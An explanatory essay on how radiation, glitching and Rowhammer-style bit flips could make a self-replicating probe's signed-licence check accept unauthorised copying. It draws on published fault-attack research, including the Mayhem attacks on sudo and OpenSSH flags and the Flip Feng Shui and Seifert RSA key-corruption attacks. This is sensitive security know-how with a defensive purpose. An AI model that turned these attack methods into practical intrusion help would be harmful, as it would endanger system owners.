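# Radiation, Hardware Faults and False Acceptance in the Licence Checks of Self-Replicating Probes

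## What the licence check does and the two ways it can fail

A self-replicating probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that would fly to another world, mine material there and build copies of itself, which would fly on and do the same. The idea grew out of the self-replicating machines that the mathematician John von Neumann described in the late 1940s. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence later took it up as a way to explore a galaxy, as Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* recounts. Nobody has built such a probe. The nearest engineering work concerns the Moon. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), published by NASA, proposed a lunar factory that could build copies of itself, and Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University in Ottawa, has 3D-printed an electric motor as a step towards a lunar replicator.

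The factory is the part of the probe that builds copies, and the blueprint is the stored instructions it follows. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes von Neumann's scheme, in which the machine uses its instructions in two ways. First it follows them to build a new machine that has no instructions of its own. Then it copies them without following them, inserts the copy into the new machine and switches that machine on.

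Designers would want to bound this process because it compounds. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, gives the population after *i* generations as P = (1 + r)^i, where r is the number of offspring that each machine builds per generation. With two offspring each, thirteen generations yield about 1.6 million machines. For the whole Galaxy he allows 24 generations and arrives at 424 billion. (The formula itself gives 282 billion; the larger figure matches a sum over all the generations, which counts surviving parents more than once.)

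Researchers disagree about how dangerous this is. Ellery told Universe Today that he is "not convinced of how realistic it is", since machines can spread only as far as their resources allow. He still wants safeguards, partly to address public fear and partly because he thinks the technology is too valuable to give up. Carl Sagan and William Newman took a harder line in 1983, arguing that no intelligent species would release such machines. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) answers such objections by arguing that the danger of uncontrolled copying is a reason to limit copying, not necessarily to stay at home. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) rejects a separate argument from computability theory, that self-replication can never halt, on the ground that species do go extinct.

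One way to limit copying is to require a replication licence, a digitally signed message that permits a probe to build a stated number of copies. Hardware and software on board the probe, together called the verifier, would check the licence's signature using the makers' public key.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A digital signature lets the recipient of a message confirm who approved it and that nobody has changed it since. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to share. Signing a message requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. In a sound scheme, nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. A probe could therefore carry the public key to check licences without being able to license itself.

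Most schemes sign a short digest of the message, called its hash. A hash function turns a message of any length into a number of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same message always gives the same hash, changing one letter alters about half of the hash's bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the makers multiply the primes 3 and 11 to get n = 33. Their public key is n together with the exponent e = 3. Their private key is the exponent d = 7, which they choose so that e × d = 21 leaves remainder 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. If a licence hashes to 4, the makers compute 4^7 = 16,384 and divide by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The verifier computes 16^3 = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets remainder 4, which matches the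 hash it computes separately from the licence. If someone had altered the licence so that it hashed to 5, the two values would not match.

Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can find d and sign whatever they like. Real systems pad the hash before signing it and use an n of 2,048 bits or more, which no present computer can factor. A large quantum computer could factor it, so designers of a probe that flies for centuries would have reason to prefer a scheme without that weakness.

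### One licence, from receipt to copying

The simplest licence check that standard parts allow would run as follows.

1. The makers write a licence that names the probe, the number of copies and a serial number. They hash it, sign the hash and transmit both licence and signature.
2. The probe's receiver stores the message. The factory stays off.
3. The verifier confirms that the licence names this probe and that its serial number is new. Without the serial number, an old licence could serve again and again.
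4. The verifier hashes the licence.
5. It reads the makers' public key from memory, applies the arithmetic to the signature and compares the result with the hash.
6. If the two agree, it records a "yes", and the control system enables the factory.
7. The control system counts the copies and turns the factory off when the licensed number is complete.

The scheme's strength lies in steps 4 and 5, which handle hundreds or thousands of bits. Step 6 passes on only a yes or no. In a careless design, that answer is a single bit in memory or a single branch in a program, and changing it does not require the private key.

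The licence check can fail in two ways. In a false acceptance, copying goes ahead although no valid licence permits it, which may produce a machine that can make more machines. In a wrongful refusal, copying stays blocked despite a valid licence that permits it. The makers then lose copies they wanted and perhaps the mission, because a probe ten light years away that reports a refusal will wait at least twenty years for an answer.

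A device fails closed if damage makes it block copying, and fails open if damage makes it allow copying. Freitas and Merkle reproduce the rules of BattleBots, a televised robot-combat contest, as a model for keeping control of replicators. The rules give a simple example of failing closed. All autonomous functions start disabled until a specific remote command enables them, and a fail-safe must cut power to motion and weapons within one second after the transmitter stops. This covers a lost signal, but a receiver with a fault that mimics the signal would keep the robot running.

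Freitas and Merkle also describe a genetically modified tobacco plant with one gene that prevents its seeds from germinating and a second that represses the first, so seeds with both genes can grow. Crossing the plant with ordinary tobacco separates the genes, and the resulting seeds cannot grow. The plant fails closed if it loses the second gene, which acts as the permission, but would presumably fail open if it lost the first, which acts as the lock. A verifier may likewise fail closed under one kind of damage and open under another.

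### Forged licences and faulted verifiers

A forger can break the cryptography, for example by recovering the private key from the public one or by finding a second message with the same hash as a genuine licence. The verifier then works correctly but accepts the forged licence. Stealing the private key has the same effect. Longer keys and better algorithms help against forgery but not against theft.

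If a fault disturbs the verifier's comparison or its stored answer, the factory can start even though the signature is invalid or missing. A random number has about one chance in 2^256 (roughly 10^77) of matching a 256-bit hash, but those odds offer no protection if a fault turns the "no" into a "yes". Secure boot, in which an ordinary chip checks the signature on its software before running it, relies on the same kind of check, and attackers have got past it by disturbing the chip.

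Damage to the licence itself is much less worrying, because the signature makes the scheme fail closed. A flipped bit in the message changes the hash, so the comparison fails and the probe refuses. This is a wrongful refusal, which a second transmission can correct. The difficulty is all in damage to the system that reads the message.

A fault, in this context, is any physical disturbance that changes stored data or the course of a computation. Faults differ in cause and in duration:

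| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural** | A particle sets off a brief pulse in the circuit that compares the two numbers | A particle flips a bit of the stored public key, or years of radiation wear out a transistor |
| **Deliberate** | An attacker dips the chip's supply voltage at the moment of comparison | An attacker uses a laser to change a stored bit |

A bit flip is a change in a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call it a single-event upset when one particle causes it. Glitching is briefly disturbing a chip to cause a fault on purpose. A common result is an instruction skip, in which the processor behaves as if one instruction were missing.

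A fault's duration matters because running the check a second time will usually avoid a transient fault but will encounter a persistent one again. Scrubbing, in which a circuit reads memory at intervals and corrects errors before they accumulate, can fix some persistent faults, but not a dead transistor. The cause matters because natural faults occur at random, so a design can rely on two of them seldom affecting the same check, whereas an attacker can choose the moment and try again. Causing a fault deliberately requires access to the chip or its power supply. People have that access before launch, and other equipment on board might have it afterwards if the designers let it share the chip's power supply. This last possibility is an inference from how glitching works on Earth.

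Unlike ordinary electronics, a self-replicating machine can have heritable faults, which pass to its offspring. Whether a fault is heritable depends on its location. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) states the condition formally for von Neumann's machine, requiring that a random change to the instruction tape reappear in the first offspring and that a random change to the machine not reappear. By analogy, a probe's offspring should not inherit damage to its verifier, but they should inherit damage to the verifier's description in the blueprint.

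### What engineers have proposed for probes

Most published safeguards for replicators aim to keep copies accurate or limit their number. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and Eiben set out several layers of defence for a lunar replicator, including error-correcting codes and control over scarce supplies. Ellery later judged that, of these two, only the codes would carry over to an interstellar probe.

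An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to data so that a circuit can find and repair damage. If any two valid codewords differ in at least 2e + 1 places, a word with up to e flipped bits is still closer to its original than to any other codeword, so the circuit can restore it. Ellery and Eiben would apply such codes to the blueprint in several nested layers, so that the machines do not drift from generation to generation. They note that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one wrong bit in 10^9, and they call one in 10^15 desirable for a population of up to a million machines. For safety-critical functions, such as a limit on the number of generations, they suggest storing several copies and taking a majority vote.

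They also notice that the codes and the population limit depend on each other. The codes slow divergence but don't stop it, so errors will eventually surface if the population outgrows its limit, and the codes also protect that limit. They end by doubting schemes that would permit learning or evolution and try to steer it, because, they argue, partial control gives an illusion of control.

An error-correcting code repairs random damage, but unlike a signature, it doesn't show whether the makers approved a copy. Anyone can compute the code's redundant bits, so an attacker who rewrites the blueprint can supply matching ones.

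Ellery's 2022 paper comes closer to that question with a copy counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. The blueprint would be stored in magnetic core memory, an old, radiation-tolerant technology made of small magnetised rings, with a tail of blank cells attached. Before each replication, the machine physically removes one cell from the tail, so the count falls by one (C_{i+1} = C_i − 1), and the offspring receives a tail of the reduced length. Copying ends when the tail is gone. Ellery prefers physical removal to a software counter because he considers it more robust. Producing two offspring per generation requires a second counter, and he warns that a malfunction in it could lead to uncontrolled copying, which he likens to cancer.

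The counter needs no contact with home, which is an advantage over a licence at interstellar distances. But the makers fix the limit at launch and cannot extend it for a probe that does well, or withdraw it from one that does not. A licence would let them decide copy by copy, but it depends on a working verifier.

Neither proposal includes a signature, and there is no known published analysis of faults in a probe's licence verifier. Freitas and Merkle discuss the general idea of an "embedded replication veto", a switch inside the replicator that blocks copying under defined circumstances. A licence reverses that default by blocking copying under all circumstances except one. Existing devices are the only basis for inferring how damage would affect such a check.

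### A factory without a verifier

Even a verifier that never erred would control only its own factory. Freitas and Merkle explain that von Neumann's design had to be capable of universal construction, roughly the ability to build whatever its instructions described, because he was interested in machines that could evolve into more complicated ones. A probe with that ability could build a second factory that has no verifier. It might do so during a properly licensed run if the blueprint had changed, or piece by piece if the designers let the factory make tools and spare parts without a licence.

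Freitas and Merkle argue that a replicator could be made safer by giving up universality and still be able to copy itself. A probe limited in this way could build fewer kinds of things, whether by mistake or by design. It would still have to be able to build a factory to copy itself, and the blueprint would determine whether the new factory included a verifier.

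## Damage to the checking program and its stored answer

The licence check fits in ten lines of pseudocode, an informal notation halfway between English and a programming language. This is how a programmer might write it without faults in mind:

```
 1  ok = 0
 2  licence, signature = wait_for_message()
 3  if licence.probe == MY_NUMBER and licence.serial > last_serial:
 4      h = hash(licence)
 5      v = apply_key(signature, PUBLIC_KEY)
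 6      if v == h:
 7          ok = 1
 8  if ok != 0:
 9      last_serial = licence.serial
10      build_copies(licence.copies)
```

Here `MY_NUMBER` is the probe's own number, `last_serial` is the serial number of the last licence it used, and `ok` is the stored answer, where zero means no. Suppose that these three values and the number of copies each take up 32 bits, and that exactly one bit flips.

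Line 1 sets the stored answer, `ok`, to zero, meaning no. The program then waits at line 2 for a message, which may take years to arrive. If any of the 32 bits of `ok` flips during the wait, the answer is no longer zero. No later line resets it, since line 7 can only write a 1, so the next message starts the factory even if that message is only static. Swapping lines 1 and 2 would cut the exposure to the fraction of a second that the check takes.

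Damage to the licence before line 4 almost certainly leads to a refusal, because the hash changes. A flipped bit in the signature also leads to a refusal, and with RSA this is certain. The flip changes the signature by a power of two, which is never a multiple of the odd number n, and signatures that leave different remainders on division by n always give different results. In the RSA example with n = 33, the genuine signature was 16, which is 10000 in binary. Flipping the last bit gives 17, and 17^3 = 4,913 leaves remainder 29 on division by 33 instead of the required 4.

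Line 3 relies on two numbers that the probe stores itself, so the makers' signature does not protect them. If `MY_NUMBER` changes from 6 (110) to 7 (111), the probe will refuse its own licences and accept correctly signed licences meant for probe 7. If `last_serial` drops from 12 (1100) to 4 (0100), licences 5 to 12 will count as new again, and the probe could reuse any that are still in the receiver's memory. A flip that sets a high bit could instead raise `last_serial` by about a million, and the probe would then refuse every licence the makers are likely to send. Line 9 writes `last_serial`, so an error there has the same consequences.

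Lines 4 and 5 do most of the work and are the safest place for a flip. An error partway through the arithmetic produces a number that matches nothing, and the probe refuses. (A flipped bit in the stored public key usually has the same result, although an attacker can sometimes exploit the altered key.)

Line 6 is much more vulnerable. On the processor it becomes a comparison followed by a conditional branch, an instruction that jumps past line 7 if the two numbers differ. If a flip turns "jump if different" into "jump if equal", the probe refuses every genuine signature and accepts every false one. Line 3 still rejects messages that carry the wrong probe number or an old serial number. The same flip at line 8 is worse, because any message that fails any test then starts the factory. If the message is random noise, the field for the number of copies also holds a random number, about two billion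 on average.

Line 7 runs only after a genuine match, so a flipped bit in the 1 it writes can at worst cause a wrongful refusal.

### Damage between the check and the copying

Line 10 uses the number of copies after the check is over. Suppose a valid licence permits one copy. In binary, 1 is 01 and 3 is 11, so flipping one bit after line 4 can turn a licence for one copy into an order for three. The signature was genuine and every instruction ran correctly, but this is a false acceptance because no valid licence permits the two extra copies. Of the 32 possible flips, one gives zero copies and the other 31 give more than one, up to 2,147,483,649.

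Security engineers call the gap between checking a value and using it "time of check to time of use", and for a factory it could be very long. If the check takes a hundredth of a second and building a copy takes a year, the permitted number of copies has to stay correct in memory for about three billion times as long as the check takes. The counter of finished copies has the same weakness, since a bit flip that lowers the count leads to extra copies.

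Attackers on Earth already compromise programs by changing their data. Chen, Xu and colleagues showed in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* that FTP, SSH, Telnet and HTTP servers are vulnerable to attacks that alter data in memory without redirecting the program's control flow, the order in which its instructions run. These attacks show that changing the right data can be enough to compromise a program, but they were deliberate, so they don't show how often a random bit flip would change that data.

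Two small changes to the probe would help. Storing the number of copies in a two-bit field would limit it to three. Before each copy, the probe could also hash the licence again and compare the result with the verified hash. This would catch any change to the licence since line 4, but the new comparison would need its own branch.

### Branches that differ by one bit

A single bit flip can invert line 6 or line 8 on x86 processors, the family found in most desktop computers and servers. Olesen, Bossen and Joensen (2017) list the instruction codes in *Off by a Bit*, a master's thesis from Aalborg University. In one common form, the code for "jump if not equal" ends in the byte 1000 0101 and the code for "jump if equal" ends in 1000 0100. The last four bits give the condition, and each condition differs from its opposite only in the last bit. All sixteen patterns of those four bits are valid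 conditions, so a flip in any of the four produces another working branch.

In *An experimental study of security vulnerabilities caused by errors*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2001) tested how often a random flip in such code would let someone in. They used two server programs, one for FTP (file transfer) and one for SSH (encrypted remote login). They injected single-bit control-flow errors into the sections that authenticate users, which made up about 2–8% of each program's code, and examined the activated errors, those in instructions that the program went on to execute.

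Of the activated errors, 1–2% compromised security and left what Xu and colleagues call a permanent window of vulnerability. Another 43–62% crashed the program, and 7–12% caused fail-silence violations, in which a program keeps running and produces wrong results when it should stop. The rest, roughly a quarter to a half, presumably had no visible effect.

Crashes therefore outnumbered permanent compromises by at least twenty to one, which is mildly encouraging for a probe, since a crashed verifier cannot approve a licence. But about 8.5% of the crashing errors also opened a temporary window of vulnerability. These made up roughly 4–5% of all activated errors, a larger share than the permanent compromises. On a probe, a verifier might similarly switch the factory on and then crash. If the factory runs until it receives a stop signal, the crash would leave it running.

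The 1–2% figure applies only loosely to a probe. It comes from two x86 programs from a quarter of a century ago, and it gives the chance of a compromise per activated error, not per year of flight. In a login server, most bit flips land in code unrelated to passwords. A dedicated verifier would be far smaller, so fewer particles would hit it, but nearly all of its code would be sensitive. In *Modeling and evaluating the security threats of transient errors in firewall software* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2004), the same group injected errors into two Linux firewalls and modelled the resulting security violations. A firewall's job is closer to a verifier's, since it lets some messages through and blocks the rest.

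Xu and colleagues say a key reason for their results is that the codes for conditional branches can differ by only one bit. They designed and evaluated a new encoding that reduces or eliminates the problem. In general, valid codes should differ by at least two bits. One simple way to do this (not necessarily theirs) would be to add a fifth bit to the four condition bits, set so that the number of 1s is always even. A single flip would make the number odd, and the processor could treat the result as an invalid instruction and stop. Changing the x86 codes would break existing software, but the makers of a probe could choose or design another processor.

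A deliberate flip differs from a random one because an attacker can look for the right bit in advance. Olesen and colleagues built an emulator that flips chosen bits in a running program, and used it to defeat three popular programs with one flip each. They found the target bits by hand, which they call laborious, so their cases prove that such bits exist but don't give the odds of hitting one.

Their attack on `su`, a program that lets one user act as another, inverted a branch that lets the system's administrator through without a password. Everyone else then got through without one, although the later password comparison was intact. They compiled `su` without the usual optimisations to keep the machine code readable. A licence verifier with a shortcut, such as a pre-launch test mode that skips the signature check, would have the same weakness even if its ten main lines were perfect.

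In their work on an SSH server, setting the variable named `success` crashed the server instead of letting them in, because later code used data that the server had not yet initialised. The check therefore failed closed by accident. A flip in an earlier variable let them log in with no credentials.

They also point out that damaged code stays damaged until the computer loads the program again. On a probe, an inverted check could stay inverted for the rest of the flight unless scrubbing repairs the code or the computer reloads the program from a clean copy.

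### Faults that change several bits of an instruction

A glitch can disturb much of an instruction at once, whereas a particle may flip only one bit. In *Glitching Demystified* (2021), Spensky, Machiry and colleagues emulated such glitches on ARM Thumb, a set of 16-bit instructions common in small embedded chips. For each conditional branch, they took every possible combination of the sixteen bits, forced the chosen bits either to 0 or to 1, and ran the result. They counted a fault as a success if the instruction straight after the branch ran when the branch should have jumped over it.

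Faults that turned 1s into 0s made the program skip the branch more than 60% of the time. The rate was below 30% for faults that turned 0s into 1s, and in between for faults that flipped bits in both directions. In the verifier, skipping the branch at line 6 or line 8 lets the program run the lines that the branch protects.

These percentages cover all 65,536 masks for a 16-bit instruction, so they are not the odds for a single flip. Only 16 of the masks mark exactly one bit, and a typical mask marks about eight. The figures are therefore more relevant to glitching than to radiation. They are worrying for glitching because Spensky and colleagues regard changes from 1 to 0 as the most likely effect of the cheaper methods, which disturb a chip's voltage or clock.

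They first suspected Thumb's all-zero instruction, which does nothing. Branch codes contain few 1s, so clearing a few bits often produces it. But when they changed the emulator to treat that instruction as invalid, the success rate hardly changed, because too many other damaged branches also turn into instructions that let the program carry on. They suggest placing invalid codes between the valid ones, much as in the remedy for x86, but they could not test this against physical glitches without making a new chip.

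### Why "anything but zero means yes" is fragile

Line 8 follows a common convention in the C programming language, where zero counts as false and every other number counts as true. This is a poor way to store the answer because damage is more likely to turn a no into a yes than the reverse. If `ok` is 0, a flip in any of its 32 bits produces a yes, whereas if `ok` is 1, a single random flip has only a one in 32 chance of hitting the last bit and producing a no.

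Writing line 8 as `if ok == 1` reverses these odds without adding overhead. Only one of the 32 possible bit flips now turns a stored 0 into a yes, and any flip in a stored 1 produces a no. Programmers can go further by using two long, unrelated bit patterns for yes and no. *Mayhem* (Tol, 2023) recommends a pair in which 19 particular bits would have to flip to turn one into the other.

Spensky and colleagues found some physical support for this by disturbing the clock of an ARM chip while it ran loops that it could leave only if a condition changed. About 0.7% of these glitches ended a loop that waited for a variable to hold anything but zero, compared with about 0.35% for a loop that waited for zero and about 0.45% for one that waited for a specific 32-bit number. The specific number did no better than zero because most of the successful glitches against it left the variable unchanged and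 apparently affected the comparison or the branch instead. A better code for "yes" therefore protects the stored answer but does little to protect the instruction that tests it.

The fullest study of stored answers is *Mayhem* (2023), by Adiletta, Tol and colleagues. It uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory using only software. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes the neighbouring rows leak charge until some of their bits flip. An attacker who can run a program on the same machine can therefore corrupt another program's memory.

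Adiletta and colleagues targeted the short-lived variables in which a program keeps its answer, whereas earlier attacks had mostly targeted larger areas of memory or programs' code. Keeping the answer in a register, a small store inside the processor, did not protect it, because a program often copies its registers to memory when it pauses or calls another routine, and reads them back afterwards. If a bit flips while the copy is in memory, the program loads the altered value back into the register.

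`sudo`, the program that gives Linux users administrator rights, treated any stored password comparison result other than zero as a match. The researchers made 5,334 attempts over ten and a half hours and gained administrator access 11 times. The target variable was in the vulnerable piece of memory in only 1,989 of those attempts. Bit flips also hit neighbouring variables, but the program still ran to the end.

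OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, contains both kinds of test. One variable, `authenticated`, must equal 1, so only a flip in its last bit lets an attacker in. Any other flip locks out even a user with the right password. Another variable, `result`, only has to differ from zero, so a flip in any of its 32 bits lets an attacker in. Adiletta and colleagues attacked `result` and reported two logins without the correct password in about an hour and a half.

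Their last experiment is the most similar published one to a faulted licence check. A small client program set a variable called `pass` to 0, waited for a message from a server and checked the server's signature using OpenSSL, a standard cryptographic library. It then treated the server as genuine if `pass` was not zero. The attacker played the server and could delay the reply until a bit had flipped. The client accepted a false signature after 27 minutes of work on average, or 36 minutes when it kept `pass` in a register. The attack needed no flaw in the cryptography, because the client set its answer to no and then waited, as lines 1 and 2 do.

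### The dispute over OpenSSH

The OpenSSH result is the basis for an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, OpenSSH might allow a login without authentication because the variable `authenticated` "does not resist flips of a single bit".

Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, rejected the entry as bogus in September 2025 (Miller, 2025, *CVE-2023-51767*). He considers it "the platform's job to provide a coherent execution environment" and warns that if applications had to make up for faulty hardware, there would be "little end to the redundant defensive checks" they needed. He also objects to the experiment because the researchers paused OpenSSH at the right moment using signals (messages between running programs), which an ordinary user cannot send to a program that runs with administrator rights.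 He adds that each connection gets its own process with its own memory layout, which makes the variable hard to locate.

Adiletta (2025) replied that his team had not filed the entry and that its description seemed wrong. He defended the paper, saying that it had stated its timing assumption openly and was mainly about simple 0/1 flags that guard sensitive actions. In a message quoted in the same reply, the developer known as Solar Designer agreed with Miller's judgement but shared the worry about flags. He was especially concerned about programs that grant access based on another program's exit code, which has only 256 possible values. His own software had used 32-bit patterns for that purpose since about 2002.

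Jacob Bachmeyer (2025) also mostly agreed with Miller, though he thought OpenSSH was a special case because it sits on a security boundary. In his view, the entry's validity depended on whether the server ever waits for network data while one of the vulnerable variables is in use. If it does, an attacker could prolong the wait without special rights. If it doesn't, and there is no other way to delay it, the entry is bogus.

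The argument then moved from the flaw to the paper. Miller wrote that the researchers had attacked a modified version of the server in an unrealistic setting, and that saying so "doesn't detract from your findings". Theo de Raadt, founder of OpenBSD, the project that develops OpenSSH, called for an apology or a retraction. Adiletta declined but offered to clarify the SSH case in the abstract. Miller replied that nobody had shown any of the proposed techniques working against the unmodified program. Peter Gutmann (2025) wrote that developers often face reports of flaws that exist only in altered code, and that the general feeling was that they had to put up with them. The database now marks the entry as disputed. The `sudo` developers accepted the finding and rewrote their check.

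Miller seems right that the experiment does not show that an outsider can break into a normal OpenSSH server. But his objections concern how an attacker could reach the variable at the right moment, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit without administrator rights or deliberate timing. Cosmic rays strike at random, so the success rates from Rowhammer cannot be used to estimate how often radiation would hit `ok`. The logic of the test still applies to a probe, because once a bit of `ok` has flipped, line 8 gives the same result whatever caused the flip.

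The argument about responsibility applies less well to probes. OpenSSH runs on computers that its developers neither build nor choose, so they can reasonably leave faulty memory to the manufacturers. The makers of a probe would be responsible for both the hardware and the program. They could still put most of the protection into the hardware. Miller's warning is a reason to do so, since every extra check in the program adds another comparison and branch that a fault can hit.

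## Damage to the public key and the signature arithmetic

The public key that the verifier applies at line 5 has to stay intact in memory for the whole flight. A flipped bit in it normally makes the probe refuse genuine licences, which is a safe failure unless a forger exploits it. With RSA, someone who knows the damaged key can sometimes compute a matching private key and sign licences that the damaged verifier will accept.

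The danger is easy to overlook because a verifier holds no secrets. The public key must stay unchanged even though anyone may read it. Gueron and Seifert (2006) argued in a conference talk that using only public information does not make RSA verification inherently secure.

### A toy key with one flipped bit

Suppose the makers choose the primes 53 and 61, whose product is n = 3233, and the public exponent e = 17. Their private exponent is d = 2753, because 17 × 2753 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (53 − 1) × (61 − 1) = 3120. If a licence hashes to 100, its signature is the remainder when 100^2753 is divided by 3233, which is 1391.

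In binary, 3233 is 110010100001. If a particle flips the bit worth 4, the stored number becomes 3237, which is 3 × 13 × 83. A forger who knows these factors can repeat the makers' calculation. The product (3 − 1) × (13 − 1) × (83 − 1) is 1968, and 17 × 1505 = 25,585, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 1968, so the forger can use d = 1505 to sign for the damaged key. The forger's signature on the same licence is 2551.

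The verifier gets these remainders and compares them with the hash, 100:

| | Intact key (3233) | Damaged key (3237) |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine signature, 1391** | 100: accepts | 2405: refuses |
| **Forged signature, 2551** | 355: refuses | 100: accepts |

The flip has swapped the two signatures. Every instruction in the verifier still works, so a test of the program would find nothing wrong.

### Why a damaged key is easier to factor

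The toy key is easy to factor even when intact, but a real n is the product of two large primes of about the same size, which is the hardest kind of number to factor. A flipped bit destroys that form. *Flip Feng Shui* (Razavi, Gras and colleagues, 2016) conjectures that the altered number has the same pattern of prime factors as a random odd number, which usually has several prime factors of very different sizes.

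Small factors are much easier to find. The running time of the elliptic-curve method, a standard factoring algorithm, depends mainly on the size of the factor it finds and only slightly on the size of the whole number. The forger divides out each factor in turn until a quick test shows that the remaining number is prime. The forger therefore does not have to search for the largest factor, and the difficulty depends on the size of the second largest.

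Razavi and colleagues expect a random 1,024-bit number to have six or seven different prime factors. The second largest has 215 bits on average, but there is a 26% chance that it has fewer than 128 bits and is easy to find. For a 2,048-bit number, that chance is about 12%. They estimate that flipping an arbitrary bit in a key of 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes the key efficiently factorable 12–22% of the time.

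This matters for a probe because a forger would not need to reach it or cause the fault. At 12%, about 245 of the 2,048 possible single flips in a 2,048-bit key would give a factorable number. Since n is public, a forger could factor all of these in advance, sign one false licence for each, and transmit the whole set. If radiation had caused any of those 245 flips, one of the licences would work. This is an inference, and it assumes that the probe lets a sender try hundreds of licences. A probe that reported refusing genuine ones would also tell anyone listening that its key might have changed. (The makers could use the same method themselves, to license a probe with a damaged key.)

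Muir (2006) points out in *Seifert's RSA Fault Attack* that an attacker who can set the public exponent e to 1 defeats the check, because raising a number to the power 1 leaves it unchanged. The "signature" is then just the padded hash, which anyone can compute. Muir thinks random faults would rarely do this. In a 2,048-bit key with a 17-bit exponent, only one of the 2,065 possible single-bit flips would. But such a flip always exists for the usual exponents, 3 and 65,537, because each is one more than a power of two and becomes 1 if it loses a single bit. The makers could avoid this by building the exponent into the circuit or by refusing to use an exponent of 1.

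### Faults while the key is being copied

Jean-Pierre Seifert described the first attack of this kind in 2005. His target is a device that keeps n in protected read-only memory and copies it into working memory for each check. The attacker first changes some of the lowest bits of n on their own computer until the result is prime, which makes the private exponent easy to calculate, and uses that exponent to sign a message. They then present the message to the device repeatedly, causing a random fault during the copying each time, until the copy happens to match that prime.

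Seifert took the idea from a hack of Microsoft's Xbox, a games console meant to run only software signed by Microsoft. The hackers had changed an internal value in a predictable way, whereas Seifert's attack works with random changes. He analysed how the odds behave as keys grow, but did not give them for a key of practical size.

Muir supplied those figures and made the attack easier. For a 1,024-bit key, an attacker who accepts only a prime has to examine about 355 altered versions on average to find one. Muir noticed that any number that is easy to factorise will work. If the attacker divides out all prime factors below about a billion and then tests whether the rest is prime, the average falls to 19.

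This greatly reduces how much of the key the faults have to cover. If they randomise four adjacent bits of a 1,024-bit key, there are fifteen altered versions, and the chance that at least one is usable is 56%. If one is usable, the attacker needs about sixteen attempts on average to produce it. For a 2,048-bit key, randomising six bits raises the chance of a usable version above 50%. Muir also examined the Xbox's own 2,048-bit key and found that setting one byte to zero gave a number he could factor easily, while zeroing another gave a prime.

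These were calculations, and Muir knew of nobody who had tried the attack on a device. Van der Elzen came closer to a physical test in *Using Fault Injection to weaken RSA public key verification* (2018), a student project at the University of Amsterdam and the security company Riscure. He glitched the supply voltage of an ARM chip while it copied 64 bytes between two parts of memory. Of 3.2 million glitches, 6.4% changed the copy in a way useful to an attacker. Most of these ended the copying early, about 8% skipped a single step and left a gap, and only 1% flipped single bits. He could skip one chosen byte in about 1.7 of every 1,000 attempts, which at twelve attempts per second gives a 95% chance of success within two and a half minutes.

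Van der Elzen then simulated such gaps in 1,234 RSA keys of 512 to 4,096 bits, assuming that a skipped byte stays at zero. His computer had 60 seconds to factor each of the 146,512 altered keys and succeeded with 7.6% of them. Every original key had at least one altered version that the computer could factor. His results show that each half of the attack works separately, but he did not have time to try a forged signature on a real verifier.

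Read-only memory therefore protects the key while it is stored, but not while it is on its way to the processor. For radiation, storage is the greater worry. Peter Gutmann's *Radiation-induced Cryptographic Failures and How to Defend Against Them* gives the example of a device that signs a message every six hours, whose key spends about two million times as long in memory as the signature takes to compute. The ratio would be much larger for a probe that checks a licence once in decades. Gutmann adds that a particle hitting memory will corrupt it silently, while one hitting the processor will often crash it.

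Gutmann ranks RSA among the mechanisms most robust to faults, while Muir calls authentication based on factoring "somewhat fragile", but they are considering different machines. Gutmann is mainly concerned with devices that sign messages and might leak their private keys. A probe has no private key to leak, so Muir's assessment is the relevant one.

### Flip Feng Shui

Razavi and colleagues carried out the complete attack in 2016, using Rowhammer to cause the faults. They attacked a cloud server that ran virtual machines (simulated computers sharing the same hardware) for several customers, with one machine belonging to the attacker and another to the victim.

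Many such servers save memory by keeping only one copy of identical pages (fixed-size blocks of memory). The attacker first hammers their own memory to find a location where a useful bit will flip. Because the victim's key is public, the attacker can then fill that location with an exact copy of the page that holds it. When the server merges the two pages, it may keep the attacker's copy, and the victim then reads its key from memory that the attacker knows how to corrupt. The attacker hammers again to flip the bit, then factors the altered key.

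Razavi and colleagues used this to log in to a victim's machine through OpenSSH. They also attacked the software updates of Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, by corrupting both the address the victim's machine fetches updates from and the key it checks them with. Neither attack needed a bug in the software. They report that, for any RSA modulus from 1,024 to 4,096 bits, a few dozen flippable locations will include at least one that gives an easily factored key.

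In a mailing-list thread named after *Flip Feng Shui*, Florian Weimer (2016) asked why an attacker would target the key when they could flip bits in the program instead. If they can do that, he argued, software alone can't be a sufficient defence. Jeff Burdges replied that the key is often the better target when the fault is random. Both points apply to a probe. A random flip in a program has to hit one of a few critical bits, whereas about one in eight flips in a 2,048-bit modulus may be usable. But any code that checks the key is also in memory, so it can be damaged too.

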